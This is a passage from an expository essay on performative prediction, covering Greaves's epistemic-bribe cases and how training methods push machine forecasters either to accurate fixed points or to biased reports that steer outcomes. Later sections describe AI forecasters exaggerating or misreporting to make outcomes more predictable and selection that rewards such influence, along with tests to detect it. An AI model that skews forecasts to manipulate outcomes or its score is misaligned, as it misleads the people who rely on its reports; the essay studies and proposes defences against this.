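As the number of forecasters grows, the report approaches the fixed point, 0.7. Each forecaster still wants the event to be predictable, but she has too little influence to gain by exaggerating. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that if every weight is small enough, all the reports, their average and the resulting chance lie close together. They do not show that an equilibrium always exists, and they leave open what happens when forecasters have private information or report repeatedly.

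The bank benefits more from competition than the charity does. A single newspaper would announce that a run is certain. With a hundred equally influential papers, in one equilibrium each prints about 0.097 and the chance of a run is about 0.099, but in others they print about 0.595 or about 0.907. Competition almost removes the exaggeration, but it does not determine which of these nearly accurate forecasts the papers will print. No paper can calm the town by changing its figure alone.

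Unequal weights can make the public average less accurate than the reports of the forecasters with the least weight. Suppose one forecaster for the charity has half the total weight, and very many small forecasters share the other half. The small ones have almost no influence, so they report the true chance, about 0.703. The large one reports about 0.725, and the public average is about 0.714. Readers would do better to look at the small forecasters' reports instead of the average, but Oesterheld and colleagues point out that if all readers did this, the average would no longer determine the outcome and the model would not apply.

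When forecasters are near-copies of one another, the benefit of having many of them also depends on their decision theory. Suppose ten copies of the same program each forecast the charity appeal with equal weight. Under ratificationism, each copy treats the other nine reports as settled, and 0.705 is the only ratifiable report. Under EDT, each copy takes its own report as evidence that the other nine will print the same figure. The expected chance of success conditional on printing p is then 0.56 + 0.2p, as it would be for a single forecaster, so all ten print 0.767. Adding more copies under EDT would not bring the report closer to 0.7.

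## Deciding whether a false belief may be accepted for greater accuracy overall

In the charity appeal, the report with the best expected score overstates the chance of success by about five percentage points. The error can be much larger when one score covers several beliefs, because a person may then get the best total by believing something she can see is false. Greaves describes such a case, Imps, in the same paper as Leap and Promotion, and philosophers have debated it since 2013.

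### The children in the summerhouse

Emily is walking in a garden, and a child is playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse nearby. They can read her mind, and if her credence that there is a child in front of her is y, each of the ten will come out to play with chance 1 − y/2. She has to settle on eleven credences, one that the child is in front of her and one for each of the other ten coming out.

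The sums are the same as in Embezzlement with ten propositions in the files, so the lowest expected squared error Emily can achieve for a given y is

(1 − y)² + 10(y/2)(1 − y/2) = 1 + 3y − 1.5y².

| Credence that the child is there | Credence in each of the other ten | Loss on the child | Expected loss on the ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 2.44 |
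| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.475 | 1.285 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Greaves calls this an epistemic bribe. If Emily gives up one obvious truth, she gets ten others exactly right.

Accepting the bribe improves expected accuracy under some measures but not others. However, Konek and Levinstein (2017) point out in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* that for any measure one can devise a case in which accepting some bribe improves it. For example, the logarithmic rule imposes an infinite penalty for giving a truth zero credence, but under that rule Emily would still do best to have a credence of just under 0.06 that there is a child in front of her. Her expected penalty would be about 4.2 (in natural logarithms), compared with 6.9 if she were certain the child was there.

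### Why the decision theories recommend denial

Emily's belief causes the other children to stay in or come out, and she knows how they would respond to any credence she might have. EDT and CDT therefore agree, as they do for a published forecast, and both recommend denying the obvious. In Embezzlement, CDT recommends against this because the colleague has already acted.

For the same reason, deliberation leaves denial at the top of her ranking, and denial is the only ratifiable option in the causal sense.

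Yet denial is not a fixed point, that is, a set of eleven credences that match the chances they produce. The child is on the grass whatever Emily thinks, so the only fixed point gives credence 1 to the child being there and one half to each of the other propositions. If she denies that the child is there, all eleven propositions are certain to be true, but she gives one of them credence 0. With the other children's behaviour held fixed, she could cut her loss from 1 to 0 by accepting what she sees.

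But the children's behaviour would change with her credences. If she became certain of all eleven propositions, each of the ten children would have only a one-half chance of coming out, and her expected loss would be 5. So Emily knows that another set of credences is more accurate than her own, but that adopting it would make her less accurate than she is now.

### The challenge to epistemic consequentialism

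Epistemic consequentialism is the view that the right thing to believe depends only on the goodness of the consequences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* summarizes it as the claim that the epistemic good comes before the epistemic right. In its most developed form, accuracy-first epistemology, the basic good is accuracy. Supporters of this form have tried to derive the familiar rules for credences from accuracy, such as the rule that credences should obey the laws of probability.

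Early arguments of this kind considered only cases in which adopting a credence does not change the probabilities of the relevant states. The proof that strictly proper scoring rules reward honesty depends on the same condition. Greaves asks what happens without it. Any sensible measure of overall accuracy combines the accuracy of all a person's credences, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh an error about what is in front of them. Yet most people would call Emily irrational for denying that the child is there. Konek and Levinstein describe Greaves as concluding that epistemic rationality is not consequentialist, or at least that accuracy-first epistemology fails to capture our ordinary idea of it.

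Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, makes a more general objection that does not depend on mind-reading children. Critics of utilitarian ethics often complain that it would sacrifice one person's happiness for a greater total. Berker argues that consequentialism about belief leads to equally implausible trade-offs, between propositions rather than people. Suppose a scientist could win a research grant only by coming to believe a falsehood, and the research would teach her a hundred truths. Those truths may give her a reason to want the false belief, but they are not evidence for it.

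In a sequel, *The Rejection of Epistemic Consequentialism* (2013), Berker argues that whether a belief is justified depends on how things appear to the believer, on her evidence and on how her beliefs fit together, and that consequentialists are wrong to look instead at what the belief brings about. Emily's evidence shows that there is a child, so on this view she should believe that there is one.

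The view is less helpful in Promotion and Leap. In Promotion, Alice's chance of promotion is 1 minus her credence that she will get it. In Leap, Bob's chance of clearing the chasm equals his credence that he will. Neither has complete evidence about the outcome until they know their own credence. Once they know it, only a credence of one half fits Alice's evidence, while any credence fits Bob's.

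A drawback of Berker's position is that it also gives up one explanation of why people ought to follow their evidence. As *Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology* explains, a consequentialist can say that following the evidence gives people the best chance of reaching the truth. Someone who rejects consequentialism has to find another explanation or treat the requirement to follow evidence as basic.

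### Judging a belief apart from the act of adopting it

Konek and Levinstein keep accuracy as the basic good but argue that Emily should refuse the bribe. They distinguish the state of having certain credences from the act of adopting them.

They explain the difference with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the man buys margarine, but both the list and the detective's notes have butter. The man's mistake is in what he bought, and the detective's is in what he wrote. Acts are supposed to make the world fit our desires, but beliefs are supposed to fit the world. On this account, an act is good to the extent that it causes good outcomes, while a belief is good to the extent that it is accurate, and its influence on the world doesn't count in its favor.

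Let c(w) be Emily's credence that w is the actual world, and c(w‖b) her credence that it would be actual if she adopted the set of credences b. Let I(b, w) be the inaccuracy of b in w. Normally, the expected inaccuracy of the act of adopting b is

Σ c(w‖b) · I(b, w),

and that of the state b is

Σ c(w) · I(b, w).

The credences that score best under the formula for the act are performatively optimal, because the weights in that formula change with b. The formula for the state keeps its weights fixed as b changes, as the test for performative stability does.

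Fixed weights led to bad advice for the cyclist about locking her bicycle, and Greaves objects that a theory with fixed weights gives answers that depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Konek and Levinstein reply that every plausible theory of epistemic value has this dependence. They evaluate a person's whole set of credences, so they use the finest division she can make, in which each possibility settles the truth of everything she has an opinion about.

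The formula for states does not by itself rule out Emily's denial. Under a strictly proper rule, anyone with coherent credences expects them to be less inaccurate than any others, so if Emily convinced herself that there was no child, she would approve of her denial. Konek and Levinstein therefore add a principle, Deference to Chance, which requires a person who knows the chances to use them when estimating accuracy, even where her own credences differ. Emily knows that the chance of a child being there is 1, so she should rate acceptance as more accurate. They concede that the principle is not fully general, because people could be bribed to hold false beliefs about the chances themselves.

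On their account, a person is epistemically irrational if and only if she prefers, or given her evidence ought to prefer, some other set of credences to her own. In Imps, Emily must be certain that the child is there. Alice must have a credence of one half. Bob may have any credence, because each one matches the chance it produces. In all three cases, the permitted credences are exactly the fixed points.

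The verdict on Promotion gives Alice limited help. As in Arrogance, a credence of 0.2 gives her reason to prefer 0.8, and a credence of 0.8 gives her reason to prefer 0.2. One half is the only credence at which there is no other she ought to prefer, but at 0.2 she has no epistemic reason to move to one half in particular. Konek and Levinstein accept this because they think epistemic rationality is about which states are bad to be in rather than what to do.

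They also deny that evaluating the act is an epistemic matter. One could just as well assess building the Large Hadron Collider, or reading one's sister's diary, by how much accuracy it would bring. A person who leaves the diary closed may miss some truths, but her beliefs are no less rational for it. If Emily cares only about accuracy and can choose her beliefs, she has a practical reason to take the bribe, but she will be epistemically irrational once she has taken it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, arguments from accuracy also govern activities such as gathering evidence. On this view, assessing those activities would seem to be a practical matter too.

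The most obvious drawback is lower accuracy, since Emily accepts an expected loss of 2.5 when she could have had 1. Konek and Levinstein reply with an example. Someone who wants a gift to match his partner's wishes could buy her socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks. The gift would match perfectly, but only because he had changed her wishes to suit it. In their view, Emily's denial would produce accuracy in the same wrong way.

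Another drawback of the theory is that some people cannot be rational whatever they believe. In a variant of Promotion, the boss is certain to promote Alice if her credence that she will be promoted is below one half, and certain not to otherwise. Every credence she could have is then wrong, as every report was for the traffic service, and therefore irrational. Konek and Levinstein compare her with a woman choosing between two buttons that are rigged so that whichever she prefers pays less. They blame such cases on the world rather than on their theory. This reply will not satisfy readers who think it must be possible to meet a requirement of rationality.

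### Ratifying a credence

James Joyce's 2018 chapter, *Accuracy, Ratification, and the Scope of Epistemic Consequentialism*, brings ratifiability into the dispute. In Imps, a ratifiability test can accept or reject Emily's denial that there is a child on the grass, depending on what the test holds fixed. If it treats adopting a credence as an act with effects, only denial passes. It rejects denial only if it treats the credence as an estimate. The test then supposes that Emily has settled on denial and the children have responded, and identifies the credences that would best match the chances in that situation. Denial fails because the child is still on the grass.

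In this form, the test permits a credence of 1 for Emily, one half for Alice and any credence for Bob, the same verdicts Konek and Levinstein reach. It does not require Deference to Chance, because Emily judges each set of credences she might adopt using the evidence she has now rather than the opinions she would have after deceiving herself.

The drawbacks are similar. No belief passes the test in the variant of Promotion, and every belief does in Leap. The test also needs an argument for holding the chances fixed when Emily knows that her belief would change them. The formal definition of ratifiability does not provide one, but the idea that beliefs should fit the world might.

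### Accepting the bribe

Richard Pettigrew defends the consequentialist verdict, also in a 2018 chapter. Roth (2026) describes Pettigrew's position as an error theory in *You should believe and desire what would be best*, a handout for a talk at the University of Toronto. On this view, we judge beliefs by whether the evidence supports them, which is a good rule of thumb because following the evidence usually makes people more accurate. But the rule misleads us in the rare cases where a badly supported belief would lead to many accurate ones. If so, our intuition about Emily is a poor guide.

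Maximizing expected accuracy leads Emily to deny that the child is there, Alice to adopt a credence of one half, and Bob to be certain either that he will succeed or that he will fail. This position has the advantage of applying one principle to every case. Its drawback is that gaining enough other true beliefs would justify giving up any belief, however strong the evidence for it.

In *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, Caie lists two further results that conflict with ordinary judgement. One is that a rational person must sometimes violate conditionalization, the rule that her new credences should be her old ones conditional on what she has learned. In Imps, for example, if Emily learns that there is a child and conditionalizes on this, her credence that there is one becomes 1, but the most accurate policy is to make it 0.

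The other result is that her credences must sometimes break the laws of probability. The variant of Promotion shows this if we score Alice on two propositions, that the boss will promote her and that he will not. If her credence in the first is one half, he is certain not to promote her, and her penalty on that proposition is 0.25. If she also has a credence of 1 in the second, her penalty there is zero, and no other pair of credences has a lower total. But these two credences add up to 1.5. The best coherent pair, one half in each, has a total penalty of 0.5.

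Caie doesn't regard any of this as a clear refutation. Consequentialism in ethics also has surprising results. When a simple theory gives the right answers in most central cases, he finds it a delicate question whether such results are counterexamples or discoveries.

Caie himself objects that consequentialism often fails to distinguish rational credences from irrational ones. The expected accuracy of adopting a credence depends on the person's opinions about what would follow if she adopted it. If she cannot entertain some of the possibilities and has not ruled them out, the expected value is undefined. A child who wonders whether it will rain, for instance, may never have thought about credences, let alone how accurate each would make her. In such cases, Caie argues, the theory implies that every set of credences is permissible, or that none is, or that rational assessment does not apply.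 Emily knows exactly how the children respond, so the theory gives a definite verdict in her case, but it may give no useful verdict on ordinary beliefs about the weather.

### Believing what it would be best to believe

Roth defends Counterfactualism, his name for the view that people should believe what it would be best for them to believe. His main argument concerns self-defeating beliefs. Suppose an investigator's friend Artie is the murderer, and all the evidence suggests it, but she does not believe it. The sentence "Artie is the murderer and I don't believe it" is then true, and her evidence supports it. If she should believe whatever is true, or whatever her evidence makes likely, she should believe this sentence. But if she did, it would be false, because she would then believe that Artie is the murderer. Counterfactualism avoids this mistake because it evaluates the belief as it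 would be if she held it.

Roth also argues from a principle he calls Normative Invariance. If a person may do something, she should still be permitted to do it on the supposition that she does, because a permission that disappeared when she used it would not be a real permission. His proof that Counterfactualism respects this principle depends on an assumption about nested conditionals that, as he says, existing theories of conditionals do not predict.

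Counterfactualism alone might imply that Emily should take the bribe, so Roth adds the principle that causing other good beliefs or preventing bad ones does not make a belief better. Accurate beliefs about the ten children then don't count in favor of her denial, which would be a bad belief because it would be false. In Leap, Roth allows a climber to believe either that he will succeed or that he will fail. Roth does not discuss Promotion, but if accuracy is what makes a credence good, a credence of one half is best for Alice.

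This principle prevents trade-offs between beliefs, but not a bias within a single belief. Suppose a fundraiser's private confidence affects the charity appeal as the published forecast did. If the best credence is the one with the lowest expected squared error, it is 0.767, although holding it would make the chance of success 0.713. To get 0.7, Roth would have to measure a credence by its distance from the chance rather than the outcome. He mentions both falsehood and lack of evidential support as ways for a belief to be bad, and here it matters which one he uses.

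Roth also objects to the other views. Against Pettigrew, he argues that if we judged beliefs only by their evidence, the sentence about Artie should seem acceptable to believe, but it seems terrible. Against Konek and Levinstein, he argues that separating states from acts implies that the investigator should believe the sentence, even if she should not choose to. They have a good answer. While she doubts Artie's guilt, she should prefer a state in which she believes the sentence, but on their account that state would be impermissible as soon as she was in it. Their account instead permits the sensible state, in which she believes that Artie is guilty and rejects the sentence.

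Roth also asks about desires. Suppose a person can see that the first box is full of mud, but someone will put good presents in the even-numbered boxes if she comes to want the first one. He thinks she should refuse to want the mud, just as Emily should refuse to deny the child, and that Konek and Levinstein cannot say so because desires are not supposed to fit the world. Their paper is about belief, so they could add a separate account of desire, but the parallel suggests that direction of fit is not the whole explanation.

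### Believing a falsehood and announcing one

Publishing a forecast is an act, so a rule that beliefs must fit the world does not settle what to publish. Suppose the summerhouse children could not read Emily's mind and responded only to what she said. She could announce that there was no child, while remaining certain that there was one, and expect the other ten to come out. All eleven of her beliefs would be true, though one may object that she misled her listeners. If someone scored her announcements instead of her beliefs, she would still do best to deny the child, with a loss of 1 instead of 2.5.

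The charity's forecaster is in the same position. If she prints 0.767, she knows that the chance of success is 0.713, and her private credence can match it. Calling Emily's denial irrational therefore does not by itself give a reason against printing 0.767. The objection would have to be that readers may take the printed figure as her estimate, or that she has a duty or contract to publish what she believes.

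Reasons about what to publish can have exceptions that reasons about belief lack. A newspaper makes a bank run less likely by printing a probability for it slightly below 0.1. One might think that protecting depositors justifies this small understatement, or that readers' trust matters more, but neither view commits anyone to approving of false beliefs.

Roth cites a related proposal by David Barnett that a person may assert whatever would be sufficiently likely to be true if she asserted it. Oesterheld and colleagues' standard of honesty, which accepts any report at or very near a fixed point, is a natural counterpart for printed probabilities.

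Someone can announce a belief she doesn't hold only if she can keep her real beliefs to herself. In Greaves's cases, Alice is hopeless at play-acting and the children read Emily's mind, so neither can send the useful signal without having the belief.

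## Telling which rule a trained forecaster follows

A machine-learning system can produce forecasts without reasoning about decision theory. Its developers score its reports and use the scores to adjust it. The method of adjustment largely determines whether the system ends up at a fixed point or at the performatively optimal report.

### Two gradients for one forecast

In gradient descent, developers repeatedly work out how the loss would change if the system's output changed slightly, and then move the output a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a program forecasts the charity appeal, with f(p) = 0.56 + 0.2p, and donors read its figure. After it prints p, the appeal either succeeds (y = 1) or fails (y = 0), and the Brier loss is (p − y)². By then y is a recorded number, so the developers differentiate with respect to p alone and get 2(p − y). On average this is

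2(p − f(p)) = 1.6p − 1.12,

which is zero at 0.7, the fixed point. If they could also differentiate through the donors' response, they would get

2(p − f(p)) + (1 − 2p)f′(p) = 1.2p − 0.92,

which is zero at about 0.767, the optimum. The extra term, (1 − 2p)f′(p), is the effect of making the appeal's result more or less predictable.

| Report p | Chance f(p) | Gradient with the outcome as given | Gradient with the response included |
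|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.66 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | −0.16 | −0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 0.72 | 0.704 | 0.032 | −0.056 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

A negative gradient means that training raises the report. Between 0.7 and 0.767, the two gradients push the report in opposite directions.

Oesterheld and colleagues say that training which takes the outcome as given has a "stop-gradient" in front of the outcome, named after a function in machine-learning software that passes a number on unchanged but treats it as a constant when differentiating. The charity's developers don't need to insert one, because they have no formula for the donors' behavior that could be differentiated.

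The choice of scoring rule affects the speed of this training but not where it can stop. For two outcomes and a smooth rule, the average gradient of the score is G″(p)(f(p) − p), where G is the expected score of an honest report. If G″ is positive, the gradient is zero only at a fixed point, where f(p) = p.

With the Brier loss and a step size of η, each average step moves the report a fraction 2η of the way to the chance it produces. Small enough steps therefore approach a fixed point if the slope of the map there is below 1, as with gradual deliberation. For the charity with η = 0.1, a report that starts at 0.3 comes within 0.05 of the fixed point after 12 average steps. Repeated retraining, in which the developers set the report to the best one for the last observed chance, gets that close in two steps. On the bank map, both methods lead to 0.1 or 0.9, as deliberation does. If the developers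 use single outcomes instead of averages, they must also shrink the steps over time, or the report will keep fluctuating around the fixed point.

### Learning from the scores of different reports

Other training methods reflect the donors' response without anyone having to model it. In policy-gradient training, the program varies its reports at random, and the developers adjust it to make high-scoring reports more likely. The donors respond before each report is scored. If the reports scatter evenly around an average m by a constant amount, the expected loss changes with m at the rate 1.2m − 0.92. Training therefore moves m to 0.767, where that rate is zero.

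Developers can also have the program keep a running average score for each permitted report and print the report with the highest average. If it tries every report often enough, each average approaches that report's expected score, with the donors' response included, and the report with the highest average is the performative optimum. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that both methods lose the protection of the stop-gradient.

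The protection may last a long time if the influence is mild. Printing 0.75 instead of 0.70 lowers the charity program's expected loss by only 0.0025, while the loss on a single forecast varies by around 0.2. The program would need about 54,000 trials of each report before the expected difference was twice its standard error. On the bank map, where 1 scores better than 0.1, about 335 trials of each report would be enough.

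Researchers have developed more efficient ways to find the optimum. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) uses data from each deployed model to estimate bounds on the losses of untried models, so developers can discard many without deploying them. The search converges to the performative optima. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) trains a model to minimize the full loss, including the effect of the shift that the model causes. In experiments on synthetic data and credit scores, this did about as well as ordinary training when the feedback was weak and better as the feedback grew stronger.

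### Retraining when the data respond

Perdomo and colleagues introduced the general version of this problem in 2020. Developers fit a model with parameters θ, deploy it, collect the resulting data, and fit a new model to them. The data are ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by a distance d shifts the distribution of the data by at most εd. The size of the shift is the earth mover's distance between the two distributions, which is the least average distance the data points would have to move to turn one into the other.

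They prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is curved enough that ε is below γ/β, which is twice the convexity threshold given earlier. For the Brier loss on a single forecast, this condition is a slope below 1 in absolute value. The charity appeal is a special case of one of their examples, in which a forecast affects a biased coin. The stable forecast is ½ + μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is ½ + μ/(1 − 2ε), where μ is the coin's original bias. With μ = 0.16 and ε = 0.2, these are 0.7 and 0.767.

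Without the condition on curvature, retraining can fail to converge, however weak the feedback. Suppose the loss is yθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1, and the data respond so that y = εθ. If θ is positive, y is positive, and the best θ for that y is −1. This makes y negative, so the best θ is then 1. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, although θ = 0 is stable.

They also simulated a bank that predicts which loan applicants will default. The simulation used 18,357 records from a public dataset, 45% of them defaults. Applicants could change three of the ten recorded features to look safer: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many real-estate loans they held. A higher ε made these changes easier. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. Training by single gradient steps showed the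 same pattern but took longer to settle.

The guarantee for retraining applied only to the setting with ε = 0.01, and the guarantee for gradient steps applied to none of the settings, so both methods worked in cases the theory did not cover. But the applicants' behaviour followed a formula, and changing their features did not affect whether they defaulted. The simulation therefore tests retraining when people adapt to a model, but not when a forecast helps cause the outcome it predicts.

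Later papers on similar credit-scoring tasks extend the analysis:

- *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) retrained neural networks. Its theory guaranteed convergence in two of the four settings it compared and left the other two open.
- *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) tried fitting each new model to data from several earlier rounds. Over 500 simulated runs, using more rounds reduced the oscillations but sometimes raised the loss along the way. All the methods ended near the same stable point.
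- *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) considers data that also shift for outside reasons, as they might in a recession. The stable point can then move, so the paper tracks how far each method falls short of stability over time.

### Two definitions of regret

Regret is the total amount by which a forecaster's score falls short of a comparison forecaster's. The choice of comparison determines whether a forecaster with no regret is at a fixed point or at the optimum.

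Oesterheld and colleagues hold the outcomes fixed and compare the forecaster with an expert who sees the printed report p, and so knows the chance f(p), but not whether the event will happen. The expert would report f(p). If the charity program always prints 0.767, the chance is 0.713, and the expert's expected loss is lower by about 0.0028 per forecast, or 2.8 over a thousand forecasts. If the program always prints 0.7, the expert has no advantage.

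*Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* instead compares a model with the best alternative, scoring the alternative on the data it would have produced. By this definition, the program that prints 0.767 has no regret, and the one that prints 0.7 has an expected regret of about 0.0027 per forecast, or 2.7 over a thousand forecasts.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that average regret, calculated with outcomes held fixed, tends to zero exactly when average prediction error does, provided that the scores are suitably bounded and that the scoring rule and the map from forecasts to outcome probabilities are continuous. This can happen without the forecaster settling on one report. A published bank forecast that alternated between 0.1 and 0.9 would always be accurate and have no regret.

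Holding the outcomes fixed is not enough if the expert can see them in advance. An expert who predicted every outcome correctly would have a Brier loss of zero whatever the program printed. The program's regret would then equal its total loss, and minimizing it would lead to 0.767.

### Learners in an environment that knows their policy

In the examples so far, people respond to the printed report. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners whose environment also responds to their policy, the probabilities with which they choose each act. For example, other drivers may cut in front of a self-driving car because they know that cars of its type usually give way. If the car drives aggressively on a randomly chosen day, they still expect it to give way.

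Bell and colleagues analyse value-based learners, which estimate the reward from each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. They assume that the estimates become accurate if the policy settles. They prove that the learner can then settle only on a ratifiable policy, in which every act used is best given how the environment responds to that policy. If another act were better, the learner would eventually estimate a higher reward for it and change its policy.

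In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the closed box with a probability equal to the learner's probability of taking one box. A learner that always takes one box earns 10 per round, while one that always takes both earns 5. But whatever the learner's policy, taking both boxes pays 5 more on average than taking one. The only ratifiable policy is to take both, so a learner that keeps exploring can settle only on that policy, which earns 5. A learner that stops exploring early may keep taking one box because it never learns that taking both would pay more.

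A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the policy, but a learner may not reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An ε-greedy learner chooses the action with the highest estimated value except for occasional random trials, so it cannot settle on an even mixture.

A softmax learner is more likely to choose acts with higher estimates, and the lower its "temperature", the more strongly it favours them. Bell and colleagues tested such a learner on a version of the problem in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5, meeting him in Damascus is worth 0 and escaping is worth 10. The ratifiable policy, which is also optimal, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. In runs of 5,000 rounds, with at least 20,000 runs for each cooling schedule, the learner reliably found this policy if the temperature fell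 slowly enough.

Slow cooling does not always help. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three acts in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each act equally often, and they proved that learners of this kind almost surely never settle on any policy. When the learner is near the equal mixture, its updates move it away, much as deliberation moves away from 0.6 on the bank map. They also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who used the learner's own probabilities, with a win scored as 1 and a loss as −10. They plotted five runs for each of two kinds of learner, and none settled. They conjecture that learners never settle in this game, but have not proved it.

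*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) responds to these results by evaluating policies more directly instead of learning a value for each act. Its agent allows for uncertainty about how the environment depends on the policy and plans for the worst case. The implementation handles only problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes.

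A foreseen forecast raises a further question, because a learner has to try different reports: do the analysts foresee those trials? If they do, the average score for each report p reflects the chance f(p), just as it would if donors read the forecast. If they know only the program's usual policy, a trial report leaves the chance unchanged. Applied to the charity map, the main training methods lead to these reports, provided that training settles:

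| Training method | Donors read the report | Analysts foresee every report, including trials | Analysts know only the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps with the outcome as given | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Policy gradients | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.7 |
| A learned value for each report | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.7 |
| Selecting whole programs by their average scores | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.767 |

Bell and colleagues leave policy gradients to future work, so the policy-gradient row is based only on the charity map. The usual policy-gradient calculation includes the effect of changing a particular report but not the effect of the analysts learning that the policy has changed. The last row is based on earlier work that Bell and colleagues cite, in which learners assign values to whole policies and converge to the one EDT recommends.

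### What a language model's training leaves open

Developers first train a language model to predict existing text, usually with the negative of the logarithmic score as the loss. The predictions cannot affect that text, so the optimum and the fixed point are the same, and the training gives no reason to favour one over the other in a later setting where they differ.

Treutlein and Hudson suggest that such a system may learn to match its predictions to its model of the world without learning to influence outcomes, because influence never improved its score. Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* describes ways this could fail. The system might compare possible predictions by their expected scores, or it might generalize from historical data in a way that accounts for its influence once it has some. Later reinforcement learning could also reward influence if people act on the forecasts it scores.

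A model's answer to Newcomb's problem is not enough to tell how it will forecast. It could repeat arguments for taking both boxes from its training text and still choose its forecasts in a way that fits EDT. Its behaviour may also depend on the decision theory used by whoever rewards it. Oesterheld (2019) studies agents that maximize a score from an overseer, who bases the score on the expected value of the agent's act. Whether the agent's own decision theory or the one the overseer uses to calculate that value describes the agent's behaviour depends on the situation.

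### A test of influence

We can test a trained forecaster by changing how much its report affects the outcome while keeping the accurate report the same. For the charity, we can use maps of the form f(p) = 0.7 + α(p − 0.7), which have a fixed point of 0.7 for every slope α used here. A forecaster that treats outcomes as given should always report 0.7. One that minimizes its expected Brier loss should change its report as follows.

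| Slope α | Report with the lowest expected loss |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.671 |
| 0 | 0.700 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 |
| 0.2 | 0.767 |
| 0.3 | 0.850 |

To vary the slope, an experimenter could show the program's forecast to a share s of the donors and a fixed 0.7 to the rest. If the response is proportional to the share who see the forecast, the slope is 0.2s. The experimenter must also tell the program what s is.

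Showing the other donors no forecast could spoil the test. Suppose they would then give as if they had read 0.5. With half the donors in each group, the map would be 0.61 + 0.1p, and the accurate report would fall to about 0.678. An honest forecaster would change its report to match, and the experimenter might mistake this for an attempt to improve its score. To check that the accurate report has not moved, she can print randomly chosen figures and measure how donors respond.

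The experimenter can also separate CDT from EDT by running an exact copy of the program in advance, showing donors the copy's forecast, and withholding the program's own report. If the program knows this, its report is evidence of what donors have seen but does not affect them. A program that follows EDT should still print 0.767, while one that follows ratificationism or deliberational decision theory should print 0.7. The last two also give the same forecast on the charity map when donors read the report, so telling them apart would require a map with several fixed points.

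An unchanged report can have other explanations. A program that tries to maximize its score but doesn't know that it has influence will also print 0.7. If the fixed point is one half, the optimum under the Brier score stays there for any slope below one half, so the test can't detect score maximization. The scoring rule used in training can also make the change small. Under the exponential rule from earlier with K = 20, a score-maximizing program would move only from 0.7 to 0.7125 as the slope rose from 0 to 0.2.

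### Selection outside the training loop

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish three questions: whether a behaviour would improve performance, whether the training method would lead a sufficiently capable learner to adopt it, and whether this learner has adopted it. They call an incentive "hidden" if the behaviour would improve performance but training would not lead to it. A forecaster might pass the influence test because the incentive is hidden, or because training would lead it to act on the incentive but has not yet done so. In the second case, further training could change the result.

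Experiments show that adding a second layer of selection can reveal a hidden incentive. In one test, a program predicts two random quantities that each average zero, so the best honest prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. The false prediction raises the expected squared error by a little over 0.25, then lowers it at the next step by the other quantity's variance.

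Ordinary gradient descent passed this test by predicting zero for both. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best-performing fifth. With this addition, learners could fail the test at high rates. The gradient steps still did not account for the effect of a prediction on later data, but selection favoured learners that happened to benefit from that effect.

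In a second test, a learner played a prisoner's dilemma against its own past choices. It was meant to maximize only its present reward, and therefore to defect. Population-based training and Q-learning, a standard value-based method, both sometimes led it to cooperate. In a simulated content-recommendation system, population-based training also caused earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests.

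The same thing could happen to the charity program even if every gradient step pushed it towards 0.7. Suppose the developers train many versions and keep those with the lowest average loss. A version with a slight upward bias would have an advantage, and repeated selection could move the surviving versions towards 0.767. Oesterheld and colleagues make the same point about choosing training settings by total score. The developers should therefore run the influence test on the version that survives selection, and repeat it after each later round.

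Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by rotating learners through separate copies of the environment, so a learner that changed one copy would move on before it could benefit. This worked in both simple tests but not in the recommendation system, so developers cannot assume it will work elsewhere.

### Removing the feedback

Another approach is to ask for a forecast of something the report cannot influence. For example, the charity could seal some randomly chosen forecasts until the appeal ends and score the program only on those. The program would then do best by reporting the chance of success when nobody reads its forecast. If that chance is 0.66, publishing 0.66 raises it to 0.692, so the forecast is too low once people read it.

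A decision-maker can instead ask for a forecast conditional on each action she might take. As with the conditional bank forecasts, the forecaster may misreport to steer her towards an action with a more predictable result.

*Joint Scoring Rules* gives an example from Othman and Sandholm in which one action has a 50% chance of a good outcome and another has a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the decision-maker chooses the first action, and the forecaster's expected score under the logarithmic rule is −0.693. If it reports only 20% for the first action and is honest about the second, she chooses the second, and its expected score rises to −0.562. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats the outcomes symmetrically can prevent this problem if she always takes the action that a single forecaster makes look best.

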